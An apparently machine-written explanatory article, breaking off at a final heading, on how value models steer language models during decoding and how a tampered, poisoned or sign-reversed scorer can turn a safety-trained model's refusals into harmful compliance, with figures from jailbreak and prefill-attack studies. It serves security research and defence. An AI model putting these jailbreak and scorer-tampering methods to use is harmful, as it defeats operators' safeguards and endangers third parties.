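# Tampered value models and harmful output in guided decoding

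## How a value model steers a language model, and how it can be tampered with

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Developers who want different text usually train the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. Guided decoding leaves the weights unchanged. A second model scores possible continuations as the text grows, and the software favours those with high scores.

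Researchers developed guided decoding largely to make language models more helpful and less harmful, but the method works the same way whatever the scores measure. Someone who controls the value model can push a well-behaved language model toward text it would almost never produce alone, without changing the language model's weights. How serious this is depends on how the scores affect the choice of tokens and on who can access the value model.

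### The policy and its scorers

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The *policy* is the language model that proposes the text. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. A policy is aligned if its developers have trained it toward human preferences, which includes refusing some requests.

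A *reward model* takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a numerical score. Developers typically train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, adjusting the model until the preferred answer tends to score higher. The score is meant to represent human preference, safety, or whatever other standard people used to choose between the answers.

A *value model* estimates the final score of an answer that is only partly written. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that much later work builds on, gave the standard definition. Every token before the end of the answer gets a reward of zero, and the last one gets the reward model's score. The value of a partial text is then the average final score over all the ways the policy might finish it. One way to build a value model is to have the policy write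 many complete answers, score each with the reward model, and train a network to predict that final score from every intermediate point. The value model therefore favors whatever the reward model scores highly, even when that score is a mistake.

A third kind of scorer, the *process reward model*, scores each step in a chain of reasoning, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the result. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews these models. Terminology in the field is loose, and lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU, 2025) treat "reward model", "critic", "verifier", "value" and "scoring model" as rough synonyms. Here, *scorer* means any model whose scores decide which text the system uses.

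Developers have trained value models for as long as they have used reinforcement learning on language models, because the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains one alongside the policy. Most developers then discarded the value model, a practice Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) criticised in *Don't throw away your value model!*

### Why guide a model instead of retraining it

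Developers usually guide a model during decoding instead of retraining it because retraining is expensive. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, point out that a developer may have to repeat it for each application, user population and change in safety requirements. A scorer can be far smaller than the policy it guides. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper on models that read images as well as text, gives typical sizes: fine-tuning a model of one or seven billion parameters is often feasible when fine-tuning one of 70 billion is not. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, used versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to steer larger versions with up to 1.5 billion.

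Sometimes developers cannot retrain a model because they have no access to its weights or no permission to change them, which *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) gives as a reason for steering during generation. Steering is also convenient. Mudgal and colleagues combined a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness with one for length and changed the balance between them while the system was running. They also attached scorers trained for one small model to two larger ones without further training, and the scorers still performed about as well as the strongest alternative. This reuse is very attractive to a developer who replaces the underlying model every few months, but it also means that a corrupted scorer can stay in use after the model it was trained for has been replaced.

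### The reweighting rule

In its basic form guided decoding changes each token's probability by a simple formula:

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × exp(β × value)

The value is the value model's prediction for the text with that token added. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each token by the total over all tokens gives new probabilities that sum to one. The guidance strength β (beta) sets how much weight the value model has relative to the policy. At β = 0, the value model has no effect.

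The exponential comes out of an optimisation problem. Suppose one wants next tokens of high expected value, but without straying far from the policy, since a system that chases score alone soon produces bad text. The standard measure of straying is KL divergence. For a new distribution π and the policy's own distribution p, it is the sum over tokens of π × log(π/p), which is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. So one looks for the π that maximises

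β × (expected value under π) − KL(π, p).

Mudgal and colleagues proved that this problem has exactly one solution. Both terms are averages over π, so they combine into a single sum of π × log(p × exp(β × value) / π). Let q be p × exp(β × value) divided by its total, Z. The objective then equals log Z − KL(π, q). Because log Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so the solution is q, the distribution given by the reweighting rule.

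The result for whole answers is older. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as an update of belief in which the policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is treated as evidence, and the reweighted distribution is the posterior. They also showed that without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text (or on several, if they tie). They attach β to the penalty, so that it divides the reward, and a large β in their paper therefore means weak guidance.

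The token rule only approximates the whole-answer rule. Deriving exact next-token probabilities from the whole-answer solution would require summing over every possible continuation, which no computer can do for text of ordinary length. Chittepu and colleagues therefore describe their method as exact in its interpretation for whole answers and as a principled heuristic for tokens. This gap matters to a developer who needs a safety guarantee, but much less to an attacker, who can push the model toward harmful output without exact probabilities.

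Two consequences of the rule matter for tampering. First, only differences in value between tokens affect the result, because adding the same amount to every token's value cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Second, the scorer multiplies the policy's probabilities, so a token the policy gives zero probability stays at zero, though in practice language models give almost every token some tiny probability.

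### A refusal overturned

In a simplified example, an aligned policy starts its answer to a harmful request with one of three possible openings, each treated as a single token: one that leads to a refusal, with probability 0.97; one that leads to compliance, with probability 0.02; and anything else, with probability 0.01. Without steering, the policy refuses 97% of the time.

A tampered scorer might add 5 to the log-score of the compliant opening and nothing to the others. Adding 5 to a logarithm multiplies the underlying number by e⁵, or about 148.

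| Opening | Policy alone | Multiplied by | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.97 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.246 |
| Compliance | 0.02 | 148.4 | 2.968 | 0.752 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The probability of the compliant opening rises from 0.02 to about 0.75. The policy still gives refusing a probability of 0.97, but the scorer outweighs it.

Compliance and refusal are equally likely openings when the amount added is the logarithm of 0.97/0.02, roughly 3.9. Below that, refusal remains more likely. Adding 2 raises the probability of compliance only to about 13 per cent, while adding 8 raises it above 98 per cent, with the steepest rise near the break-even point. The amount added is the guidance strength, β, times the difference in value, so β affects safety as well as quality. A difference of 2.5 gives the 5 in the table when β is 2, but only 2.5 when β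 is 1.

Penalising the refusal has a different effect from promoting compliance. If the scorer subtracts 5 from the refusal and changes nothing else, the compliant opening rises to about 55 per cent and "anything else" to 27, because they share the probability the refusal loses in their original ratio of two to one. If a scorer only suppressed refusals, much of the output would be something other than the harmful answer.

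The policy conditions each token on the text already written, so the first token influences those that follow. Attackers who work through prompts alone also exploit this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), describes techniques that try to force an affirmative start in order to influence the rest of the output. An attacker with a scorer in the decoding loop can also influence every later token directly.

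### From single tokens to whole answers

Running a value model on every token in a vocabulary of many thousands at every step is slow. Practical systems reduce this work in different ways, and each method affects how much a bad value model can influence the output.

One option is to score only the k tokens that the policy ranks highest. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the remaining tokens the value of the text so far, so none of them gets an individual boost. The shortlist gives some protection against strange tokens, but little in the example above, because the compliant opening is the policy's second choice.

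Another method is to score blocks of text. In the blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues, the policy writes several candidate continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the value model scores them, and the software keeps the best one and repeats the process. When they used answer length as a simple test reward, choosing among 6 candidates per block did about as well as choosing among 50 complete answers. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* adds beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once. The policy writes B continuations of each of B partial answers, the value model ranks all B² results, and the top B go on to the next round. This version drops the KL penalty, so the output stays near the policy's usual behaviour only because the policy writes the candidates.

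Tree search looks further ahead. To choose each token, the method in *Don't throw away your value model!* runs simulations on a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation moves down the tree, favouring branches with high value, high policy probability and few earlier visits. It then adds a new node, scores it with the value model, and uses the score to update the branches above it. After the simulations, the method picks the next token based on how many times each branch was visited. On a task of steering text toward a chosen sentiment, Liu, Cohen and colleagues raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative, compared with sampling directly from the same policy. The policy had already been trained for this task, so the value model added influence beyond that training.

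*Best-of-N* is the simplest form. The policy writes N complete answers and the software returns the one with the highest score, so the scorer can choose only among answers the policy produced.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also used an implicit value as the scorer, calculated as the difference between the log-probabilities that a tuned model and its untuned original assign to the same text. They found that implicit values worked better for adjusting single tokens, while directly trained value models worked better for ranking longer chunks. This matters for security because any two related language models can together act as a scorer, without a purpose-built network.

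### Where guided decoding is used

Research on the technique is active. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes current methods as often treating alignment as a reward-guided search over the output of a frozen policy. At the main computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues reported that their value-guided dialogue model beat the unguided policy in 77.5 per cent of comparisons, with GPT-4 as judge. The same month, Chittepu and colleagues found that best-of-N was the strongest of the frozen-policy methods they tested, with results close to those of fine-tuning. Scorers for reasoning have spread furthest. Zheng and colleagues list process reward models for mathematics, code, multimodal reasoning, robotics and software agents, where they re-rank finished attempts or steer beam and tree searches.

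There is less public evidence about products, and most of it concerns choosing among complete answers. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described its own experiments in a passage reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*. Its researchers sampled several independent lines of thought and picked one by majority vote, by asking a second language model to check the work, or with "a learned scoring function". The last method is best-of-N with a scorer, used here in an experiment. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), from Microsoft Research, refers to "real-world pipelines that implement redundant answer sampling", which suggests that some deployed systems sample repeatedly. Those systems don't necessarily use a learned scorer, since a majority vote needs none. Token-by-token guidance by a value model is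 well documented in papers but much less so in commercial services, so there is little basis for assuming that the assistants most people use work this way.

### Three routes of tampering

Tampering means deliberately corrupting a scorer. An attacker can manipulate its weights, its training data, or the text it reads during use. The NIST taxonomy classifies attackers by what they control, and its categories closely match these three routes.

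Corrupting the weights requires what NIST calls model control. An insider with write access to the server has it, and so does whoever publishes the scorer. The publisher is the more worrying case because third-party models are widely used. A developer who downloads a reward model from a public repository is trusting a file that nobody can read the way they would read source code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such files large, opaque and hard to inspect, and notes that a malicious adapter, a small add-on set of weights, can change a system's behaviour without changing the base weights. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), backdoors in models, which are planted behaviours activated by a trigger, survive standard functional tests and may appear only on rare inputs.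 Signing files can prove who published a scorer and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher.

Corrupting the scorer's training data takes less access than altering the scorer itself, because the attacker needs only to insert or relabel some of the examples. Preference data is vulnerable because, as NIST observes, developers may deliberately collect it from a large number of people. NIST adds that poisoning a relatively small share of a dataset can be enough, and that researchers have used poisoning to plant backdoors. A value model learns from a reward model's scores, so a poisoned reward model can pass its fault to every value model trained on those scores, including those of developers who never saw the poisoned data.

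In the third route, the attacker leaves the scorer intact and writes text that will get an undeserved score. An ordinary user can try this with query access, the ability to submit prompts. An outsider can try it with what NIST calls resource control, by editing a web page or document that the system will later read. A scorer built from a language model is vulnerable because, like other language models, it receives instructions and data through the same channel. These kinds of access are the easiest to obtain but give the least control. An attacker who can change the weights can choose what the scorer rewards, whereas one who controls only inputs has to find errors the scorer already makes, and the gain normally lasts only while the crafted text is in the scorer's input.

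*Malice in Agentland* (2025) makes a similar division for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It studies three points of entry: poisoned training data, a base model that already has a backdoor, and a poisoned environment. The third resembles the input route, but the corruption ends up in the weights because the developer records an agent's behaviour in the poisoned environment and trains on the recordings.

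### Honest error

Scorers are often wrong even without an attacker. Mudgal and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of answers that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model picked the preferred answer 71 per cent of the time and the value models about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

Some of this is noise in human judgment. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed with one another 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Some of it arises because a value model normally learns from text the unguided policy wrote, and guidance then leads the policy to write text of a kind the value model has rarely seen. In the summarisation experiments in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, three earlier methods began to lose the reward they were meant to increase once stronger guidance pushed KL divergence past about 0.4.

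The reweighting rule amplifies accidental and planted errors equally. Accidental errors occur where the training data was thin or the annotators disagreed, and they affect the request an attacker cares about only by chance. A tampered scorer can be wrong on that request and accurate everywhere else. A few deliberate errors could go unnoticed, because a scorer that is right on 63 pairs in 100 already makes many ordinary ones.

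### Outsiders, users and the larger lock

Either an outsider or the language model's own user might want a tampered scorer. An outsider might corrupt a scorer that someone else relies on, harming the operator, who believes the system is safe, and the people it serves. A user who already runs a language model might knowingly attach a hostile scorer to get past the model's refusals, harming third parties. NIST makes the same distinction between an integrity violation, which makes a system perform against its intended purpose, and misuse enablement, which gets around the owner's restrictions on the system.

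The outsider needs one of the three routes into someone else's system, while the user needs the policy's probabilities at each step. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has these probabilities, but a company that serves its model over the internet can withhold them. NIST notes that services vary in how much control over generation they offer and in whether they return probabilities. A user who receives only finished text can still sample many answers and pick among them, but cannot reweight tokens.

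One objection to treating this as a distinct risk is that someone who could replace the scorer could often replace the policy as well. Retraining the policy to be harmful is a more direct attack than pairing a harmless policy with a bad scorer, so an attacker who could do both would have little reason to tamper with the scorer.

The objection mostly holds for users who have an open-weight model. They can fine-tune the refusals away, an attack NIST lists as fine-tuning circumvention, and a hostile scorer is just another way to get the same result. The scorer may be cheaper if the model is so large that the user can afford to run it but not to train it. The objection also holds for an intruder who has taken over a whole server.

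The objection is much weaker against an outsider in the supply chain, because the policy and the scorer may come from different sources. A careful company might take its policy from a well-known laboratory and test it thoroughly, then add a reward model from a research group's public page. Write access to the reward model would not give an attacker access to the policy. If the company runs its safety tests on the policy alone, it will find that the policy refuses 97 times in 100, but that result won't hold for the policy combined with a tampered scorer. Scorers are also portable, so one corrupted file could affect several policies and stay in place when the company upgrades. Token-by-token guidance limits this portability because it generally needs a scorer that shares the policy's vocabulary, though scoring whole passages does not. The objection also doesn't apply to attackers who work through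 training data or inputs, since they don't replace anything.

If the same people can change both the scorer and the policy in a deployment, guarding the scorer separately gains little. Otherwise, the scorer deserves the scrutiny that the policy already gets.

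## A value model trained to seek harm: the Jailbreak Value Decoding experiment

In *Probing the Safety Response Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Tencent trained a value model to predict how harmful an answer would turn out to be. They used its predictions to guide three language models, which normally refuse harmful requests, toward harmful answers. They called the method Jailbreak Value Decoding, a jailbreak being any technique that gets past a model's refusals. They present the value model as both an attack and a way to find hidden weaknesses, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, classifies it among methods that improve safety, but the experiments measure how well it works as an attack.

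Wang and colleagues measured harm using the safety score from a public reward model that rates answers on nineteen qualities. They trained their value model to predict that score from unfinished text. At each step, the value model scored only the policy's 20 most likely tokens. The researchers did not change the wording of the questions.

They drew those questions from a public collection of about 3,000, kept the 1,128 that a safety classifier marked as harmful, and had people confirm the selection. The stricter of their two measures was the share of answers that gave concrete harmful content, judged first by the classifier and then by people. An answer that agreed to help but then offered nothing counted as a failure. The looser measure was the share of answers containing a phrase typical of refusals.

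The three policies were Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all 2023 models that newer ones have since replaced. Each answered in three chat formats, the layouts that mark where the question ends and the reply begins. The first labelled the speakers as a human and an assistant. The second kept the human label but called the reply an answer, and the third also dropped the label on the question. The table gives the share of answers with concrete harmful content, without and then with guidance.

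| Policy | Human and assistant | Human and answer | Unlabelled question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 12.93% → 98.67% | 60.73% → 96.63% | 50.44% → 96.63% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.88% → 1.06% | 6.56% → 28.10% | 19.94% → 39.18% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.28% → 30.29% | 24.27% → 50.31% | 57.67% → 68.14% |

Guidance raised the rate in all nine cases, by between 0.2 and 86 percentage points. In the first format, Vicuna and Mistral had similar rates without guidance, at 13 and 10 per cent. With guidance, the rates were 99 and 30 per cent, even though Vicuna received the weakest guidance of the three models. An ordinary safety test, run without guidance, measures how often a model's usual answers are harmful, but gives little indication of how close a harmful answer is to the refusal in probability.

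### Why the chat format matters so much

Llama-2-chat's unguided rate rose from 0.88 to 19.94 per cent when the labels changed. This 19-point rise is about as large as the one the value model then added in the third format.

Chat models learn to refuse inside a particular layout. Llama-2-chat's layout wraps each user message in special instruction markers. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) tested further-trained Llama models with and without these markers and found the layouts that had them generally safer. None of the three formats in the Jailbreak Value Decoding study has them, so even the reassuring 0.88 per cent was measured outside the model's usual layout, and the study doesn't show what guidance would do inside it. A user who runs the model can pick whatever layout works best. *ChatBug* (2024) found this weakness in eight models and attributes it to the fact that the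 model has to follow the format but the user doesn't.

The first format may have been the safest for all three policies specifically because it contains the word "assistant", which the other two lack. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5 per cent accuracy, using a model's internal state at the tokens that announce the assistant's turn. The word "assistant" by itself often gave the clearest signal. The study mostly used later models and complete chat layouts, so the connection is an inference, but it fits the results.

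The format also changes how much guidance can achieve. In the earlier example, guidance raised the probability of a compliant opening from 2 per cent to 75 per cent. The same boost would raise a probability of one in ten thousand to only about 1.5 per cent. A format that makes compliance a hundred times less likely can therefore remove almost all of a hostile scorer's effect.

For Llama-2-chat in the first format, for example, guidance cut refusals from 99.12 to 86.52 per cent, a drop of about 142 out of 1,128 questions, but concrete harmful answers rose only from 10 to 12. Nearly all the responses that replaced refusals still did not give what the question asked for. Counting refusals alone would have made the attack look far more effective than it was.

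### What the 39 per cent headline hides

The study's abstract leads with the result for Llama-2-chat in the third format, where 39.18 per cent of answers gave concrete harmful content and 22.16 per cent were refusals. About 442 questions received a harmful answer with guidance and 225 without it, so the value model added roughly 217. At least 39 per cent of the guided answers neither refused nor gave concrete content.

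The figures are also the best of several attempts. Wang and colleagues trained value models on two kinds of text, the answers in a public safety dataset and answers written by the policy under attack, and reported whichever did better. They also tuned the guidance strength to each policy. For Llama-2-chat in the second format, the table gives 28.10 per cent, which they got at a higher strength than the one listed in their set-up. The listed strength had produced 22.85 per cent. These choices are acceptable in a study of how far a policy can be pushed, since a real attacker would tune too, but they make the figures upper estimates for this method and a poor guide to what an untuned hostile scorer would do.

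The study measures harm by whether a policy goes along with a request. Its own illustration of a success is an answer that states how much a named person still owes on her mortgage, a figure the model had no way of knowing and made up. Its examples of guided Vicuna output include an invented phone passcode, and a reply to a question about explosives that recommends a textbook and a licensed expert. This is the right measure for testing whether refusal training holds, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from the answers, and Vicuna's 98.67 per cent could greatly overstate that gain.

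Harmful text produced under guidance can also be used to build attacks that work without it. Wang and colleagues used the text from their value model experiment to train doctored images for attacking models that read both pictures and text. On 40 harmful questions, each asked ten times, the attack succeeded 77 per cent of the time against a model built on Llama-2-chat, compared with 16.5 per cent for images trained on 60 hand-written harmful texts. The comparison is loose, because the hand-written texts tended to produce slurs instead of answers. An image trained against a Vicuna-based model succeeded only 8.25 per cent of the time against the Llama-based one.

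### Safety in the first few tokens

Shallow safety alignment is the usual explanation for why a model that refuses 99 times in 100 has harmful answers so close by. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* to mean that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over its very first output tokens. They worked with Llama-2 and Gemma, whose safety training they considered the closest among open models to that of the leading commercial ones.

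Wang and colleagues' value model seems to have found this weak point on its own. In one case where Llama-2-chat would have begun with a refusal, a compliant opening ranked eleventh among its likely tokens, inside the shortlist of 20. Guided answers from the same model began in more than 25 different ways, many of them unlike the cheerful agreement people associate with jailbreaks. Vicuna usually complied once its answer began as a numbered list.

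A second experiment tried to separate the effect of guidance on an answer's opening words from its effect on the rest. Wang and colleagues began every answer with a fixed compliant phrase and let the policy continue, with and without guidance. For Llama-2-chat in the first chat format, the policy produced harmful content 10.27 per cent of the time with the phrase alone, 1.06 per cent with guidance alone, and 28.35 per cent with both. The value model therefore added about 18 percentage points when the opening was supplied and almost nothing when it wasn't, which suggests that the main difficulty in this format was getting the answer started.

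With Vicuna, by contrast, the fixed phrase alone gave 69.80 per cent, and adding guidance raised this only to 70.68. Guidance that was free to choose its own opening had reached 97 to 99 per cent, so nearly all of the value model's effect on Vicuna came from choosing a better opening than the one the researchers wrote.

The same experiment counts against the strongest version of the shallow-safety idea, because some of the safety training evidently affected more than the first words of a response. When Llama-2-chat was made to start with a promise of help, it still gave no concrete harmful content in nine cases out of ten. In the examples shown, it continued the promise with advice against the act. In another case, the researchers switched the guidance off partway through a harmful answer, and the model went back to refusing.

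A reply's opening can also steer a model toward refusal, and it strongly influences what follows even when it doesn't suit the question. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which steers models toward safety during decoding, includes a comparison in which every reply from Llama-3.1-8B began with a fixed refusal. A judge model accepted 99 per cent of the replies to one set of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless requests in another set rose from 10 to 29 per cent.

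Wang and colleagues also report harmful content after a refusal, but they give two hand-picked examples and no rate. In one example, the text breaks off into a garbled definition before the harmful part starts.

As the guidance strength rose, Llama-2-chat produced more harmful content and then increasingly broken text, because a value model that outweighs the policy on safety also outweighs it on grammar. On one question, the output broke into fragments before the model gave any harmful answer. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that guided decoding could not reach a readable harmful answer to that question.

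### How deep newer safety training reaches

Developers trained the three policies before researchers had named shallow alignment. Later research has mostly confirmed the diagnosis. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, again finds that safety training changes how a model behaves early in an answer but leaves its later behavior close to the original model's.

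Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A model that has begun a refusal can finish it without any safety training, because language models tend to continue a text in the direction it has taken. Training has the most effect on tokens the model finds unlikely, since the gradient on a correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Most of the learning is therefore concentrated on the few tokens that start the refusal.

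Lyu and colleagues tested the premise on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, by measuring the probability that untuned Llama models assigned to each next token. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and settled around 0.5. Their proof assumes probabilities close to 1, and at 0.5 its bound is too loose to guarantee that learning weakens at all. They describe the measurement as support for a weaker version of the assumption. The theory therefore explains a tendency and is compatible with the deeper safety that Llama-2-chat showed. It also predicts that answers can become harmful later on. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a long refusal could turn the rest of the text harmful, which lends support to the two post-refusal examples from 2024.

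Most tests on models from 2025 and 2026 fix the opening of an answer instead of guiding every token, so they are only indirect evidence about value models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and got harmful answers from all of them, although some recent reasoning models resisted better. Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the harmful text that models had to continue. After 25 tokens, refusal rates fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent in models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but after 100 tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time.

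Developers can train safety behaviour to extend deeper into an answer, with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues examined a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had learned to refuse in mid-answer. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it still refused between 47 and 61 per cent of the time, depending on the test set, whereas the ordinary version almost never did. Fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions then cut its refusal rate after 100 tokens from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at positions 20 to 100. The models in *ShallowDefend* (2026) write an assessment of the request before they decide whether to answer, which spreads the effect of safety training over the whole assessment. But the assessment is also made of tokens, so a scorer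 inside the decoding loop can influence it too.

Researchers disagree somewhat on how much to conclude. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls current alignment fundamentally shallow and deep alignment an open challenge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the evidence comes from selected models and settings and doesn't show that training changes only a model's style. The same caution seems right for value models. A current model that can be made to comply by a fixed opening probably has harmful continuations that a hostile scorer could find, but the 2024 table doesn't show how large the effect would be.

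### Does the policy's own distribution protect?

In the impact statement of *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, whose training method is called Iterative Value Refinement, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse guidance to produce harmful content. But they argue that guided decoding "inherently maintains some safety guardrails" because it works within the distribution of the base policy, which developers can align beforehand. They also list this as a limitation, since the method can't find good answers outside what the policy typically writes.

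The argument has some merit. Llama-2-chat barely moved in the first chat format, and on at least one question its text became incoherent before it became harmful. In both cases the policy offered the scorer too little to select from. Yet Liu and colleagues use a shortlist of 20 tokens for token-level sampling, the same length as in the 2024 attack, and Vicuna still went from 13 to 99 per cent with a shortlist of that length. The guardrail's strength therefore depends on how well aligned the policy is at the tokens where the scorer pushes.

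An attacked system can also comply every time while hardly leaving the policy's distribution, as measured by KL divergence per token. Suppose again that the policy gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.02. A scorer forces that opening every time, then lets the policy write the rest of the answer unaided. The KL divergence for the whole answer is log(1/0.02), or about 3.9, which comes to about 0.02 per token over an answer of 200 tokens. In their dialogue experiments, Liu and colleagues got good results at a token-level divergence of 0.3, fifteen times as much.

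A compliant opening changes the text the policy is continuing, so "the base policy's distribution" now means its distribution over continuations of a compliant answer. Safety training tends to have little effect at those positions. Llama-2-chat kept some protection there, and Vicuna kept much less. A developer who relies on the argument would need to test the policy from compliant openings, in more than one chat format, to know how much protection it has.

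### The same method with a safety reward

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a test of a hostile value model but had the opposite result. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and an "uncensored" version altered to stop refusing. They trained a value model on each language model's answers to 4,800 jailbreak prompts, then used each value model to guide both language models on 200 further prompts. A safety classifier judged the outputs.

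| Policy | No guidance | Value model trained on the aligned model's answers | Value model trained on the uncensored model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Llama-3 | 92.87% safe | 96.14% | 97.48% |
| Uncensored Llama-3 | 65.27% safe | 81.04% | 86.17% |

Liu and colleagues call the second value model "unaligned", which is misleading. It learned to predict a reward for text written by an uncensored model. They don't name the reward model they used here, but it evidently favoured safe answers, because the results would make little sense otherwise.

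For the aligned policy, the gap between the two value models is only 1.34 points, which is fewer than three answers on 200 prompts. For the uncensored policy, it is about ten answers. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the uncensored model's answers were more varied, so the value model learned more from them. That seems plausible, since a scorer can't learn to tell harmful text from safe text if it sees hardly any of one kind. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they collected answers from well-behaved policies and found very few harmful ones.

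Wang and colleagues trained some of their value models on text from safety-trained policies, with harm as the target, and those value models pushed the policies toward harm. Liu and colleagues trained a value model on text from an uncensored model, with safety as the target, and got their safest system. In both studies, the direction of guidance followed the reward rather than the source of the text. The studies differ in their policies, prompts and search methods, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a company that screened value models by the source of their training text would have rejected the best one in the table above and might have accepted one that seeks harm.

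## An aligned model's own safety preferences, reversed

Wang and colleagues struggled to collect enough harmful text to train their value model to identify harm. An attacker can build a scorer that favors harmful answers without such text. Any score that ranks safe answers above harmful ones will do, because multiplying it by −1 reverses the ranking. Safety training makes the language model's own probabilities a score of this kind.

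### The reward that training leaves behind

Preference training usually poses the same problem as guided decoding: raise the expected reward without moving far, in KL divergence, from the model one started with. It therefore has the same solution. If training reaches the optimum, then

trained probability of an answer ∝ untrained probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is now a constant fixed during training. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

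β × reward = log(trained probability) − log(untrained probability) + a constant for that prompt.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this identity to train language models on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The constant takes a great deal of computation, since it involves a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared. The difference between the two log-probabilities is called the implicit reward, or the implicit safety reward if the training was for safety.

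Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out the identity token by token. The difference in log-probability at one token, suitably scaled, equals any reward at that token plus the change in value from before to after it. Because the reward normally arrives only at the end of the answer, the difference at every earlier token shows how far that token raised or lowered the predicted final score, which is the information a value model supplies. This value doesn't exactly match the earlier definition, because it assumes that the trained model will write the rest of the answer and it includes the KL penalty.

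The algebra works for any two models, so it can't show by itself that the difference measures safety. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked whether it does on four families of open models. They took harmful requests for which people had marked a better and a worse answer, and found that the implicit reward was consistently higher for the safe answers.

An aligned model's implicit score is still rougher than one from a purpose-built reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained six language models both as implicit reward models and as ordinary reward models with a separate output for the score. The implicit versions relied more on the exact tokens in an answer and tended to do worse when answers were paraphrased or translated, though they did as well or better on mathematics and code. In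 another experiment, an implicit reward model learned to recognise one kind of route through a network with 99.3 per cent accuracy but could not write a single correct route itself. Similarly, a model trained to refuse can rank harmful answers that it would almost never produce.

### What changing the sign does

Suppose that before safety training, the same model assigned probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 to the three openings from the earlier example.

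| Opening | Before safety training | Aligned policy | Aligned policy, reversed reward applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| Compliance | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.753 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.241 |

Applying the reversed reward once exactly undoes the safety training and restores the first column. Applying it twice overshoots, and the model then complies more often than it did before safety training. "Anything else" also rises above its original 0.20, because safety training had suppressed that too. Reversal amplifies whatever the training discouraged, which can include rambling and broken text as well as harm. This probably helps explain why Zhou and colleagues found that stronger reversal typically raised the rate of harmful answers at first and then lowered it.

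The example also suggests that training a model harder for safety may leave a larger difference to reverse. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training models to different degrees of safety and reversing each one. Up to a point, safer models became more harmful when reversed, but the reversed versions of the most strongly aligned models tended to give brief replies with little room for harm. The warning in the paper's subtitle that safety alignment "may backfire" is therefore fair for models in the middle of the range but wrong for the most strongly aligned ones.

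### Two attacks from 2024

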